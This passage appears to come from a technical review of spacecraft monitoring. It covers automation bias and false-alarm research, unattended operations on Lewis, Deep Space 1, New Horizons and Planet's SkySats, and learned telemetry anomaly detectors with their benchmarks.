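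Neither a second person nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the errors followed an average of 2.6 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.8 after the ordinary briefing and 3.3 after the order to verify. No briefing reduced the number of missed events. Skitka adds that a parallel NASA study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews, though it did not test pilots working alone for comparison.

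A review of the field, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that both experts and novices show automation bias, and that training and instructions can't prevent it. But Skitka's briefing, though short, reduced commission errors by about a third.

The result for pairs suggests that adding a busy colleague to the same display achieves little. It doesn't show that a second engineer is useless in a control room, because Skitka's co-pilots were busy with sums, looked at the same screen and had only seconds to object. The formal review that nobody convened for SOHO would have brought in people with time to read the stored telemetry.

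### Why false alarms and misses have different effects

When designers lower the threshold of an alert system, it misses fewer problems but produces more false alarms. According to a theory by the human-factors researcher Meyer, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond to alerts more slowly or not at all. Misses reduce reliance, so people keep watching the raw data when no alert is sounding and have less attention for their other work.

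*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested the theory by tracking the eyes of student pilots. The 39 pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of targets and inspected each one with a camera. On the way they looked for small camouflaged objects and monitored gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds.

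One group had no alerts and another had an alert that was always right. A third group's alert produced three false alarms and one miss, while the fourth group's produced one false alarm and three misses. Wickens and colleagues counted both imperfect alerts as 60% reliable.

| | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
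| Time to respond, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time from alert to first look at the gauges, high workload | 19 s (from the failure) | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Viewing time spent on the gauges, low workload | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Camouflaged objects found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

Pilots whose alert mostly missed failures still looked at the gauges within four seconds when it did sound. Pilots with many false alarms took 16 seconds to look, then examined the gauges for about seven seconds longer than the perfect-alert group before responding. The misses also had the predicted effect of making pilots look more at the gauges and less at the objects.

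Contrary to the theory, the pilots with many false alarms watched the gauges about twice as much as the group with perfect alerts. The false-alarm group's alert missed only one failure, so those pilots had little reason to watch the gauges between alerts.

These figures are rough because each pilot saw only ten failures and the eye-tracking comparisons involved about eight pilots per group. The difference in objects found was not statistically significant. Wickens and colleagues also told the pilots in advance whether to expect false alarms or misses, so some of the slow responses may reflect the briefing rather than fatigue from experience with the alerts.

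The seven extra seconds of checking would not be a problem for a spacecraft, and flight control teams want their engineers to open the plot before acting. Checking was a problem for the pilots because the failure lasted only 30 seconds and they were busy inspecting a target.

#### False alarms affect both responses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, looked more closely at whether false alarms also reduce reliance. They gave 32 students a steering task and a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure. For one group, the alert sounded in all 40 trials with a failure and in 32 of the 40 without one. For another, it gave no false alarms but sounded for only eight of the 40 failures.

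Students with the false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alert. Students whose alert often missed took 0.37 seconds, so misses hadn't harmed compliance. But the false alarms also made students steer worse than the perfect-alert group before any alert sounded, presumably because they were already checking the gauge. Compliance and reliance were therefore separate only for misses, which reduced reliance alone, while false alarms reduced both.

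Dixon and colleagues suggest that the frequent sounds may have disrupted the steering, or that students were looking at the gauge to prepare for the next alert. They also point out that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, and may conclude that the whole system is poor. This last explanation could apply even more strongly to spacecraft. The students learned of any miss at the end of the trial, when the screen showed whether they had answered correctly. CNES learned of its heater fault after 16 days, whereas an engineer may see a detector's false alarms every morning.

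A later set of experiments, reported in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), did not find the same overlap. In these experiments, 125 people did a steering task and searched images for threats, with aids of varying quality. They adjusted their responses to alarms according to how often the alarms were right, and separately adjusted their responses to silence according to how often silence was right. It remains unclear when people treat false alarms and misses separately and when they decide that the whole system is unreliable.

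The experiments are more consistent in suggesting that people overlook more of an alert's misses when those misses are rare. Dixon's students knew that their alert missed most failures, and they overlooked only 5% of the ones it missed. Skitka's students had an aid that rarely missed anything, and they overlooked about 40% of the events it failed to announce. The tasks differed, so the exact gap means little. Still, it would be unwise to assume that engineers will catch the occasional miss by a detector that has been dependable for months.

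### How unreliable an alert can be before it does harm

Wickens and Dixon reviewed the experiments on imperfect aids in 2007 and estimated how reliable an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Wickens and colleagues report this threshold as about 70%.

Later evidence is broadly compatible with this. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids with a reliability of 85% or 96% improved people's ability to tell signals from non-signals, while an aid with a reliability of 60% did not. But the threshold seems to depend on the task. When the drone pilots had little else to do, every group found all the failures, and even the 60% reliable alerts more than halved the response time. Those alerts did harm only when the pilots were busy. The type of error also mattered. Dixon's students detected about as well with an alert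 that had many misses as with no alert, but clearly worse with an equally reliable alert that had many false alarms.

The 70% figure does not apply directly to spacecraft telemetry, because it is the share of all judgements that are correct. The hypothetical detector with 1,095 false alerts a year was correct in 363,904 of its 365,000 checks, which makes it 99.7% reliable. Software that never raised an alert would score 99.999%. When anomalies are this rare, almost any detector scores well by being right about healthy parameters.

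Predictive value, the share of alerts that are real, gives a more useful but incomplete comparison. In the group of Dixon's students with many false alarms, 40 of the 72 alerts (56%) were real, compared with 0.36% for the invented detector. But half the trials contained a failure anyway, so an alert raised the probability of a failure only from 50% to 56%. An alert from the detector raises it by a far larger factor, from 1 in 73,000 to about 1 in 275.

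It's hard to tell from the experiments which of these matters more to an operator's trust, because faults occur so often in them. Skitka's students had to deal with an event every 40 seconds on average, while the engineer in the example sees a real anomaly about once every three months. A student can learn from experience within an hour how good an alert is, but an engineer may change jobs before seeing enough real anomalies to judge.

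### When people check and when they stop

Researchers often call alert fatigue from false alarms the cry-wolf effect. The effect was clear among the busy drone pilots, who missed more than half the failures, but absent when the same pilots had time. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* argues for accepting more false alarms. In that experiment, a system with four false alarms for every miss improved people's accuracy and their performance on a second task, while systems prone to misses appeared to hurt performance. This offers designers of spacecraft alerts only limited reassurance, because the invented detector produces 1,095 false alarms for every miss.

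Many of these experiments record only whether someone acted on an alert. They leave out looking at the data first, the response most readily available to a ground engineer. Schuler therefore combined earlier experiments in a meta-analysis that treated checking and acting without checking as separate behaviours.

The more often alarms were right, the more people acted on them without checking, with a regression coefficient of 0.74. The same was true of silence, with a coefficient of 0.89. People checked more when the automation was less reliable, with coefficients of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silence, though the difference was only marginally significant. So people who lose confidence in an alert may verify it rather than ignore it, if they have the means and the time.

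Whether an engineer should verify every alert depends on how burdensome the checks are. The reasoning is the same as for the space station's crew, except that the engineer bears the burden of the check whether or not the anomaly is real. If a check always shows whether the anomaly is real and nothing else would catch it, checking is better than ignoring the alert when the alert's predictive value times the harm from a missed anomaly exceeds the burden of the check.

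The hypothetical detector finds one anomaly for every 275 alerts. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team spends about 46 hours per anomaly found. The team should check every alert if missing an anomaly would harm the mission more than losing 46 hours of an engineer's time, even though nearly all the alerts are false alarms. Many spacecraft faults would easily do more harm than that.

In an engineer's daily experience, however, skipping a check saves time immediately and almost never has bad consequences. In Schuler's experiments, participants deliberately accepted lower accuracy in spotting threats to give more attention to steering. To an observer, such a choice could look like fatigue or carelessness. A manager who wants engineers to check more alerts may have to take other work away from them, because telling them to be vigilant won't give them more time.

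### Giving people more information about an alert

Software could also help people decide which alerts to check by showing how likely each one is to be right. Schuler found that participants given this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. Even a small improvement could be valuable in spacecraft operations, where people gain experience slowly. But someone would first have to estimate these likelihoods from a handful of real anomalies.

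*Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis at Flinders University, tested an automated aid that gave its judgements in several forms, including raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions. The aid improved performance, but people fell far short of using it as well as possible, whatever the format.

These formats mostly convey how strong the aid's evidence is. An explanation can also describe the evidence itself, such as a heater temperature that is rising and falling faster than usual. An engineer could check that against the telemetry within minutes. But the explanation could also make a mistaken alert more convincing, especially to someone who is short of time and doesn't open the plot.

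In *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage*, Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026) present a NASA prototype that uses explanations of this sort. They designed it for crews too far away for Mission Control to help in an emergency. A message from Mars can take 22 minutes to reach Earth. Their test case is the space station's 2015 ammonia alarm, moved to a spacecraft on its way to Mars.

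When the alarm sounds, software ranks the possible causes, such as a real leak or a faulty reading. A small talking robot confirms that the crew is isolated and asks what they noticed, and a mobile robot goes to inspect the suspected heat exchanger. As evidence comes in, the software revises the ranking and the talking robot explains why. The assistant can request information within set limits, but the crew must approve any consequential action. The system also distinguishes a failed measurement from one that found nothing, which could have helped SOHO's team when a stopped gyroscope showed zero roll.

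The demonstration used synthetic telemetry and a simulated ammonia reading to run the whole sequence, from the alarm to the reset of a mock component, which shows that the parts work together. Lopez-Francos and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations improve diagnosis or make people too trusting. They propose to study accuracy, workload and trust later, perhaps in a simulated habitat. Participants would stand in for astronauts, who may have to act before anyone on Earth can answer. Flight control teams would still need a separate trial, because they can usually consult the manufacturer, compare stored telemetry and wait for another pass.

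## Spacecraft left unwatched for hours or weeks

Everyone in those experiments sat in front of a display while the faults occurred. Flight control teams are often not watching, because the spacecraft is out of contact, night shifts are expensive, or a probe will be cruising for years with little to do. Automation then has to keep the spacecraft safe by itself, and on some missions it also determines when a person next checks on it.

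Leaving a spacecraft unwatched is safe only if it can survive alone until somebody checks on it and responds. The team's schedule shows when the next check will be, but the survival time is an engineering estimate, and for NASA's Lewis satellite that estimate was badly wrong.

### Lewis: a night without a crew

NASA launched Lewis, a small Earth-imaging satellite, on 23 August 1997. The company TRW built and operated it under a NASA programme meant to make missions faster and cheaper. Lewis started in a temporary orbit at 300 km and was due to climb to 523 km during its first month. TRW employed a single crew, who worked long shifts and then all rested at the same time. No ground station could reach Lewis for the first seven hours of each night, but the crew was away for longer than that.

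The Lewis spacecraft had about a dozen anomalies in four days, and its ground crew resolved all but four, according to NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998). Lewis was already running on its backup processor at first contact, and the crew couldn't find out why because the recorder that held the launch data wouldn't play it back. On the morning of 25 August, they switched Lewis to its main processor and then lost contact for two orbits. When they regained contact, the spacecraft was pointing about 28° away from the Sun and had used 43% of its battery charge.

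The crew put Lewis into its safe mode, which TRW had designed to keep the solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help. They watched it for four hours, saw that it was stable and fully charged, and went to rest, leaving it unattended for about 12 hours. When Lewis began to spin with its panels nearly edge-on to the Sun, ground stations were available again, but the crew had not yet returned.

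By the time operators noticed the problem with Lewis, its battery had lost 72% of its charge, and by the next pass it had lost 82%. Each pass lasted about five minutes. The operators hurriedly devised a plan and sent three short thruster commands, two of them wrongly addressed. They never regained contact, and Lewis burned up in the atmosphere a month later.

#### Why the crew trusted the safe mode

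In safe mode, Lewis relied on one gyroscope, which couldn't measure rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. Lewis was also naturally unstable about this axis, so a spin around it would tend to turn into a tumble. A slight imbalance, perhaps between thrusters, started such a spin. As the motion spread to an axis that the gyroscope could measure, the computer fired the thrusters repeatedly to stop it. The software treated so many firings as a fault and disabled the thrusters, first on the main processor and then on the backup, which left the satellite uncontrolled.

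TRW's engineers had simulated about twice the required 72 hours, and the simulated satellite stayed stable. But the simulation left out thruster imbalance and initial spin, and it assumed the higher orbit, where there is less drag. A test with real hardware lasted only 100 minutes. The four quiet hours on 25 August added little evidence of stability, since a slow spin about the unmeasured axis could have been building up.

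SOHO's team had rushed to bring the spacecraft out of safe mode, although it could have stayed there for two days. Lewis's team expected its spacecraft's safe mode to last three days, but it lasted less than one.

TRW had chosen the single shift to save money after NASA pressed it to stay within budget. It reasoned that Lewis needed to take only one image per working day and that the safe mode would protect the satellite the rest of the time. A single shift might have been reasonable for a satellite that had worked well for months, but Lewis was two days old and had several unexplained faults. The crew could have declared an emergency, which would have brought in more people and more ground-station time. NASA's managers didn't know about the single shift until after the fatal spin.

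The crew also had little chance to get to know the satellite. TRW had not budgeted for a training simulator because it expected the crew to work beside the engineers who were testing Lewis. It then moved the testing to California and left the crew in Virginia. The test engineers had often seen a similar recorder fault in the factory and had found a way to get the data out. NASA's board thought the crew might have failed to retrieve the data because they were inexperienced with such faults.

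The single shift saved the cost of a night crew when the satellite most needed one. The board concluded that poor monitoring had made the flaw in the safe mode fatal, which implies that people on duty could have saved Lewis. They would still have had to diagnose an unfamiliar spin during five-minute passes, though the battery would have had more charge when they started.

### Deep Space 1: a radio tone in place of telemetry

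An off-duty team must have a way to learn that the spacecraft needs attention. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) tried one on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. *Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment*, by DeCoste, Finley and colleagues, describes a system in which the probe would usually send a simple radio tone, and would send telemetry only when somebody needed to see it. The aim was to use NASA's large antennas less and, according to *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations of the DS1 Beacon Monitor*, by Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, to reduce ground staff's routine telemetry analysis.

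Software on the probe worked out what the probe was doing, such as cruising, thrusting or manoeuvring. It then compared 76 telemetry channels with the limits for that activity and chose one of four tones.

| Tone | What it meant for the team | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No telemetry needed | Everything works as expected |
| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device has reset itself to clear an error |
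| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the probe's condition may worsen or data may be lost | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | Make contact immediately | A critical component has failed and the probe can't recover alone |
| No tone | The beacon is off, the antenna is not facing Earth, or a fault has prevented transmission | |

Because a tone carries so little information, a receiver can add up a faint signal over many minutes, and a smaller antenna is enough. A detector at JPL measured the signal at each of the four possible frequency spacings, picked the strongest, and checked that it stood out from the noise. The result went to the team by email or pager. If the tone meant contact was needed, somebody booked a large antenna and the probe sent a summary of what had happened since the last contact.

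The summary began with a list of events, followed by "episodes", which gave detailed readings from around the time a channel crossed a limit, and readings from related channels. Occasional snapshots of all the channels filled the gaps, and any data that engineers had requested in advance came last.

Because Deep Space 1 had a separate tone for "nominal", the team could treat silence as a reason to investigate. DeCoste and colleagues describe a proposal for another spacecraft, SIRTF, to send a signal only when it had a problem. This could have cut the time before anyone noticed a problem from 12 hours to two, but silence would have meant either that SIRTF was healthy or that it was too badly damaged to transmit.

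#### Testing the tones and retuning the limits

Between January and April 1999, the team transmitted all four tones on command, and the ground equipment detected them even when the signal was very weak. In three further tests in April, the onboard software chose the tone, and the engineer on the ground didn't know which one to expect. The detector identified the tone each time, but it was always the "interesting" tone. The engineers also had to manually correct the expected frequency by several thousand hertz.

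The team had aimed to choose the right tone in at least 95% of urgent conditions. Three tests were too few to establish that rate, and none involved an urgent condition. The team never enabled the onboard software that was meant to send the urgent tone when the probe put itself into standby. DeCoste and colleagues nevertheless considered the technology fully validated by July 1999. They had good evidence that the radio link worked, but no real emergency had led to an urgent tone and a pager message.

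The alarm limits caused more trouble than the radio. Several channels went out of limits as soon as the team turned on the summaries in February, because the team had set many limits in units such as degrees while the probe stored raw numbers. In March, the team found that a software error was turning raw values above 127 into negative ones. Then some temperatures fell below their limits only because the probe was moving away from the Sun.

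The spacecraft's engineers supplied new limits in June, but false alarms continued. The software could sample once a second, so it picked up brief excursions that the slower telemetry sent to the ground had missed. Other alarms occurred whenever the probe turned to take pictures for navigation, which changed its temperatures and power readings. The engineers confirmed that these changes were expected, so the team widened the software's definition of a manoeuvre to include the turns. The manoeuvre limits would then apply to them.

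The team also tried limits that a statistical network had learned from four months of normal data. Because onboard memory was limited, these covered only ten temperature sensors in flight. They produced three alerts during the main mission. Two came from navigation turns and one remained unexplained, so at most one of the three pointed to a real problem. In a ground test, the learned limits did detect a heater that had come on unexpectedly during a manoeuvre, although nobody had described such an event to the software beforehand.

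#### What the operators saw, and what they would have saved

The operators didn't rely on the summaries to judge the probe's condition. The main tools for viewing the summaries were on the beacon team's workstation, and each episode contained only ten samples, two minutes apart. When the beacon team asked the engineers for limits, the engineers generally provided one set for every activity, even though the software could use different limits for each.

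DeCoste and colleagues recommended introducing such summaries while engineers are still testing a spacecraft on the ground, so that operators know how to read them before a crisis. This would also help engineers who receive only nominal tones for months. They next see detailed telemetry when something is wrong, and by then may have a poor idea of what the healthy spacecraft looks like.

The savings were projections for an extended mission. The team planned to replace a four-hour weekly contact with half an hour of beacon reception and hoped to drop every second eight-hour telemetry pass. Together, these changes would have cut antenna time from 48 to 18 hours every four weeks, and its cost from $29,198 to $10,950. DeCoste and colleagues also expected substantial savings in engineers' time but gave no figure.

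The beacon's effect on mission safety would depend on whether it filled the gaps between telemetry passes or replaced some of the passes. Deep Space 1's ion engine had to thrust for most of the journey, and the probe could miss its target if the engine stopped for more than a few weeks. With one telemetry pass a week, the team might not learn of a stoppage for several days. A tone between passes would shorten that delay, but dropping passes would give engineers fewer chances to notice a slow change that hadn't crossed any limit.

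### New Horizons: months of hibernation

New Horizons, which NASA launched towards Pluto in 2006, was the first mission to use hibernation and a status beacon in regular operations, according to SpaceNews. In hibernation, the spacecraft spins to stay stable, with much of its equipment turned off. Its computer monitors the spacecraft's health and sends a "green" beacon tone if all is well or a "red" one if it needs help.

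The team started cautiously, planning to check on New Horizons seven times during its first hibernation, which lasted two weeks, Spaceflight Now reported. By the end of 2014, the spacecraft had spent 1,873 days in hibernation, about two-thirds of its flight, according to SwRI, the research institute that leads the mission's science. Its longest hibernation ended in June 2026 after 321 days. NASA (2026) reported that operators sent no commands and retrieved no data during that time, and that every weekly beacon was green.

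Routine commanding and telemetry analysis largely stop during hibernation, but planning continues. In 2017, the New Horizons team used a 157-day hibernation to prepare commands for the spacecraft's next flyby. Centauri Dreams' *New Horizons* (2018), citing a book by David Grinspoon and Alan Stern, the mission's principal investigator, puts the flight staff at fewer than 50, compared with about 450 for Voyager. Hibernation can't account for the whole difference, since Voyager had two spacecraft and used much older technology from the 1970s.

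During New Horizons' flight to Pluto, operators woke the spacecraft for about two months a year to check its systems, calibrate its instruments and stay in practice. After the 2026 hibernation, they planned to download the health data first and then run a series of checks on the spacecraft and its instruments. They could then discover a slow change that had never triggered a red tone, but it might be almost a year old.

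New Horizons had hibernated 23 times by August 2025, according to NASA (2025), and it was in good health when it woke in 2026. This is good evidence that hibernation suits the spacecraft but weaker evidence that the beacon is reliable, because a long run of green tones can't show how dependably the computer would send a red one. The team also updated the onboard fault-protection software before the longest hibernation, so the earlier hibernations tested a somewhat different system.

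A fault on New Horizons just after a weekly beacon could go unreported for seven days. The red tone would then take nearly nine hours to reach Earth, and the reply would take about as long. New Horizons can probably tolerate such delays better than most spacecraft because it is stable while spinning and its nuclear generator produces power whichever way it points. The Lewis spacecraft drained most of its battery in one night because its solar panels had turned away from the Sun.

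### SkySat: an end to the night shift

Planet, a company that photographs the Earth, has about 200 small satellites called Doves and a smaller fleet of larger ones called SkySats. *How to Effectively Operate 100's of Satellites* (McGill, 2022) describes how two people at a time used to read the logs and telemetry from every SkySat contact, around the clock. Planet has since ended the night shifts, and operators now work a normal day.

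Planet's software checks telemetry against limits and reads the satellite's event records during each contact. If it finds a single known anomaly and more than two minutes of the pass remain, it carries out a stored response, such as turning a unit off and on again, and checks whether that worked. If the response fails, or if there is more than one anomaly, it puts the satellite into safe mode. It also generates notifications when it acts. The software on Deep Space 1 only signalled when the spacecraft needed attention. Planet's sends commands before anyone has looked, which raises questions about command approval.

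#### How much work the automation saved

*Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (2024), by Pizzuto and Ziegler of the German Aerospace Center, compares several large fleets and summarises an earlier paper by Planet's engineers. Together with McGill's account, it gives four measures of the change.

| Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
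| Staffing of SkySat contacts | Two people, 24 hours a day | Regular working day | McGill |
| Manual work across the fleet | 16 person-hours a day | 3 person-hours a day | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
| Operators per satellite | 8 (2013) | 0.8 (2018) | Pizzuto and Ziegler |
| Daily monitoring of the Doves | About 4 hours | About 30 minutes | McGill |

According to a secondhand account, Planet cut active hours threefold while the number of SkySats grew fivefold. McGill gives neither figure. Going from 24 hours to an eight-hour day would be a threefold cut in the hours when somebody is on duty, which is different from the amount of work they do. Planet acquired seven SkySats in 2017 and had 21 in 2022, which is threefold growth. Fivefold growth would require a starting count of about four satellites.

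The other measures need similar care. Two people on duty around the clock work 48 person-hours a day, three times the 16 in the table, so the two "before" figures must describe different periods or different kinds of work. The number of operators per satellite can also fall just because a company launches more satellites, even if nobody has less to do.

Much of the remaining work is irregular. As of 2022, SkySat operators worked weekly rotations that included three full days of operations. They watched a satellite live only when something was wrong or it needed unusual maintenance. Anomalies still interrupted the team's software development, so McGill recommends leaving room for them in the schedule.

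Iridium, a satellite phone company, also moved its mission-planning and orbit-analysis staff from round-the-clock shifts to business hours. Pizzuto and Ziegler report that routine work in these two areas fell by 90% over about six years. Automated monitoring continued at night and notified staff remotely of problems.

#### Whether the satellites are as safe

McGill's evidence about outcomes is a chart of satellite downtime around the time Planet introduced automated responses, and it covers only the Doves. Planet has since reported that automation cut the SkySats' average recovery time by 20%. Faster recovery benefits a company that sells images, but it doesn't show whether the software misses more faults than two people reading every log would have, or whether it sometimes makes a fault worse.

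Planet can also accept risks that NASA couldn't accept with Lewis. It manages its fleets for their combined value and puts less weight on any one satellite. If one of 200 Doves fails overnight, Planet loses a small part of its capacity, and the engineers may learn something that protects the rest. Losing one of its 21 SkySats matters more, which may be one reason Planet had automated all known responses on the Doves but only most of them on the SkySats.

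#### Keeping operators familiar with the satellites

Planet's operators may stay more familiar with their satellites than people who only receive alerts, because they help write the automation. According to ESA, the SkySat operations team develops its own tools and processes. Someone has to understand a fault to write a response to it. Planet also has a test system on the ground that staff can use as if it were a satellite in orbit. Doerksen and Fischer (2021) describe it in *Autonomous Systems Validation (SysVal) environment for advancing Mission Operations* as a way to check operating procedures. An engineer who joins after the common faults have been automated will have less practice with them, and would have to get it from a system like this.

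Operators still need to be able to deal with faults that have no stored response. Another presentation by McGill describes how SkySat-20 had to raise its orbit with only three of its four thrusters. Its manoeuvres could last only 70 to 100 seconds instead of 360, so the team scheduled three a day instead of one every two days. The team also held back two other satellites until SkySat-20 had climbed high enough for the three to take up their positions.

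## Learned anomaly detectors and the tests used to score them

Planet's stored responses cover only faults its operators have already seen. For unfamiliar faults, a flight control team can use a learned detector. Developers usually test these detectors on recorded telemetry and publish a single score, without involving operators.

### Two tools in NASA's mission control

Iverson's *Data Mining Applications for Space Mission Operations System Health Monitoring* describes two learned detectors that NASA used in the 2000s, Orca and the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS). Both treat readings from the same moment as the coordinates of a point. Two readings give a point on a plane, and 13 give a point in 13-dimensional space. Points from moments when the system behaved similarly lie close together, so a point far from the rest is unusual even if every reading is within its limits.

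The readings first need a common scale. Suppose a pressure normally varies between 0 and 8,000 kPa and a temperature between 10 and 50 °C. Without scaling, a change of 1 kPa would count as much as a change of 1 °C. If the software converts each reading to a percentage of its range, a change of 1 °C counts as 2.5% and a change of 1 kPa as 0.0125%. Engineers can also give extra weight to parameters that matter more.

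Orca measures the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbours and lists the most isolated points. IMS groups points from normal operation into clusters and calculates how far each new point lies from the nearest cluster. This distance is zero if the new data match the past and rises as they diverge. IMS also calculates how much each parameter contributed to the distance.

NASA installed IMS on a flight controller's console to monitor the space station's four control moment gyroscopes, large spinning wheels that turn the station without using propellant. Two had worn out and needed replacing. Engineers and flight controllers chose 13 parameters, including vibration, bearing temperature and electrical current. They used Orca to remove unusual records from seven to ten months of archived data and trained IMS on the rest. The controllers could then get a deviation value for each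 gyroscope every second, broken down by parameter.

Iverson's evidence that this gives earlier warning comes from replays. In the replay for a gyroscope that failed in 2002, the deviation began to rise more than 14 hours before the failure. In January 2007, a bubble of ammonia gas grew in one of the station's cooling loops. Controllers noticed the symptoms on the morning of 9 January, while in the replay IMS detected the first signs late on 2 January. The deviation also spiked on 6 January because someone had commanded a change in temperature settings. A controller would have needed to know about that command to dismiss the spike. Iverson doesn't report how often the gyroscope monitor deviated when nothing was wrong.

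NASA also compared the tools with human analysts. After debris fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, NASA installed 132 vibration sensors along the front edges of each shuttle's wings. After each launch, engineers searched graphs of the vibrations for signs of an impact, and had a day or two to decide which areas needed a closer inspection. On the STS-115 mission, they found 31 possible impacts. IMS flagged 334 events, including 26 of those 31. The 26 included all six impacts that the engineers considered critical, 18 of the 23 they considered probable, and both they considered questionable.

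Only about 8% of the IMS events therefore matched something on the engineers' list. Most of the others were vibrations of the whole vehicle, which NASA later found a way to filter out automatically. The tools also found weaker signals that the engineers had missed. None of the events caused damage, so the comparison measures how far IMS agreed with the engineers but not how well either could detect a damaged wing.

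### JPL's detector: predict, compare and prune

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a JPL detector that predicts each parameter's next reading from the last 250 readings and a simple record of commands. The detector uses LSTMs, which are neural networks designed for sequences. JPL trained a separate one for each parameter so that engineers could trace an alert to its source. The error is the difference between the predicted and actual readings.

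Even a well-trained network often mispredicts sudden changes that are perfectly normal, which causes brief spikes in the error. The software smooths these out with a running average that gives recent errors more weight. It then sets a threshold from the last 2,100 errors, or 35 hours of data at one value per minute. The possible thresholds lie between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above the mean error. For each one, the software calculates

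(Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (*n* + *s*²),

and it chooses the threshold with the highest result. Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors, and Δμ and Δσ are how much they would fall without the errors above the threshold. There are *n* such errors, in *s* separate runs. The formula favours a threshold that isolates a few extreme errors and penalises one that flags many.

The last step, pruning, removes weak detections. Suppose two flagged stretches have peak errors of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the highest error below the threshold is 0.00994. The drop from the first peak to the second is 23%, but the drop from the second to the highest error below the threshold is only 7%. If the software requires a drop of at least 10%, it keeps the first detection and discards the second.

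#### Results on recorded data and on SMAP

The JPL team tested the detector on 105 anomalous stretches of telemetry, taken from incident reports for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and the Mars rover Curiosity. Precision was 87.5% and recall 80.0%, which works out to 84 anomalies found and 12 false detections. Without pruning, the detector would have found five more anomalies but raised 93 false detections instead of 12. The detector found 90% of the anomalies that a well-set limit would probably have caught, and 69% of those that were unusual only in context.

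Hundman and colleagues themselves call this precision overly optimistic. They tested only about five days of data around each known anomaly, which amounts to assuming that every parameter has an anomaly every five days. They also left out parameters that were behaving normally. In operation, those parameters would add false detections and lower the precision.

SMAP's engineers began trying the detector on more than 700 parameters in October 2017. It found "several confirmed anomalies", but false detections were a major obstacle to making it a central part of their work. The engineers were reluctant to change procedures that worked, and Hundman and colleagues write that even a couple of fruitless investigations can put people off using it. In response, the team set a minimum score for parameters that raised too many alerts, sometimes based on which alerts the engineers had marked as false.

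JPL also developed a detector specifically for Curiosity. *Telemetry Anomaly Detection System using Machine Learning to Streamline Mission Operations* (Weber, Yue and Fernandez, 2017) presents it as a way to support engineers' decisions and potentially save them time at the console. Anomalies are harder to detect on a rover than on a satellite with a regular routine. In Hundman's test, recall was lower on Curiosity (69%) than on the SMAP satellite (86%), partly because the rover did things that were missing from the short training period.

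#### Problems with the public NASA data

More than 200 publications have mentioned the data that Hundman and colleagues released. *European Space Agency Dataset and Benchmark for Real-World Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2026) summarises criticisms of the data, many of which come from a 2023 paper by Wu and Keogh. Many of the anomalies are trivially easy to detect, some labels are inconsistent, and anomalies tend to come near the end of a recording. Anomalies also make up about 9% of the data points, compared with about 1% in ESA's data.

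The recordings of the 82 parameters aren't synchronised with one another either, so researchers can't use them to test whether a detector notices unusual combinations of parameters, as IMS was designed to do.

### The ESA benchmark

The ESA benchmark was meant to fix these problems. Kotowski and colleagues released telemetry from three missions but use only two for scoring, because the third had few anomalies, all easy to detect. A detector must monitor 58 of Mission 1's 76 parameters and 47 of Mission 2's 100. The other parameters and the command records provide context. ESA's engineers chose missions with anomalies that were hard to catch with limit checks. In the standard test, developers train a detector on the first half of a mission's data and score it on the second.

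The labels give the start and end of each event for every parameter it affected. ESA's anomaly reports often leave out well-known anomalies and most of the affected parameters, so the team searched the rest of the data with the help of detection algorithms and revised the labels several times. The team acknowledges that some mistakes must remain. If a new detector finds an anomaly that the team missed, the detection will count as a false alarm.

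Operators and machine-learning specialists agreed on what matters most and gave each aspect its own measure, in order of priority:

| What operators need | What the benchmark measures |
|---|---|
| Few false alarms, and real events found | F0.5, counted by event |
| To know where to look | Whether the detector names the right subsystems and parameters |
| One alert for each anomaly | "Alarming precision", which falls with repeated alerts |
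| To know when it began | How close the alert is to the true start |
| To know how long it lasted | How well the flagged period matches the labelled one |

Counting events instead of data points prevents one long anomaly from outweighing many short ones. It also reflects how engineers work, since an alert that points to roughly the right time is enough for them to start investigating.

#### How F0.5 is calculated

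F0.5 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F0.5 = 1.25*PR* / (0.25*P* + *R*).

Suppose a recording contains ten real events. One detector raises five alerts, all correct. Another raises 20 alerts and finds all ten events, but half its alerts are false.

| | Alerts | Events found | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious detector | 5 | 5 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Sensitive detector | 20 | 10 of 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.56 |

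The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, would give both detectors 0.67. With *T* events found, *M* missed and *A* false alerts, the F0.5 score is 5*T* / (5*T* + 4*A* + *M*), so for a given *T*, one false alert lowers the score as much as four missed events.

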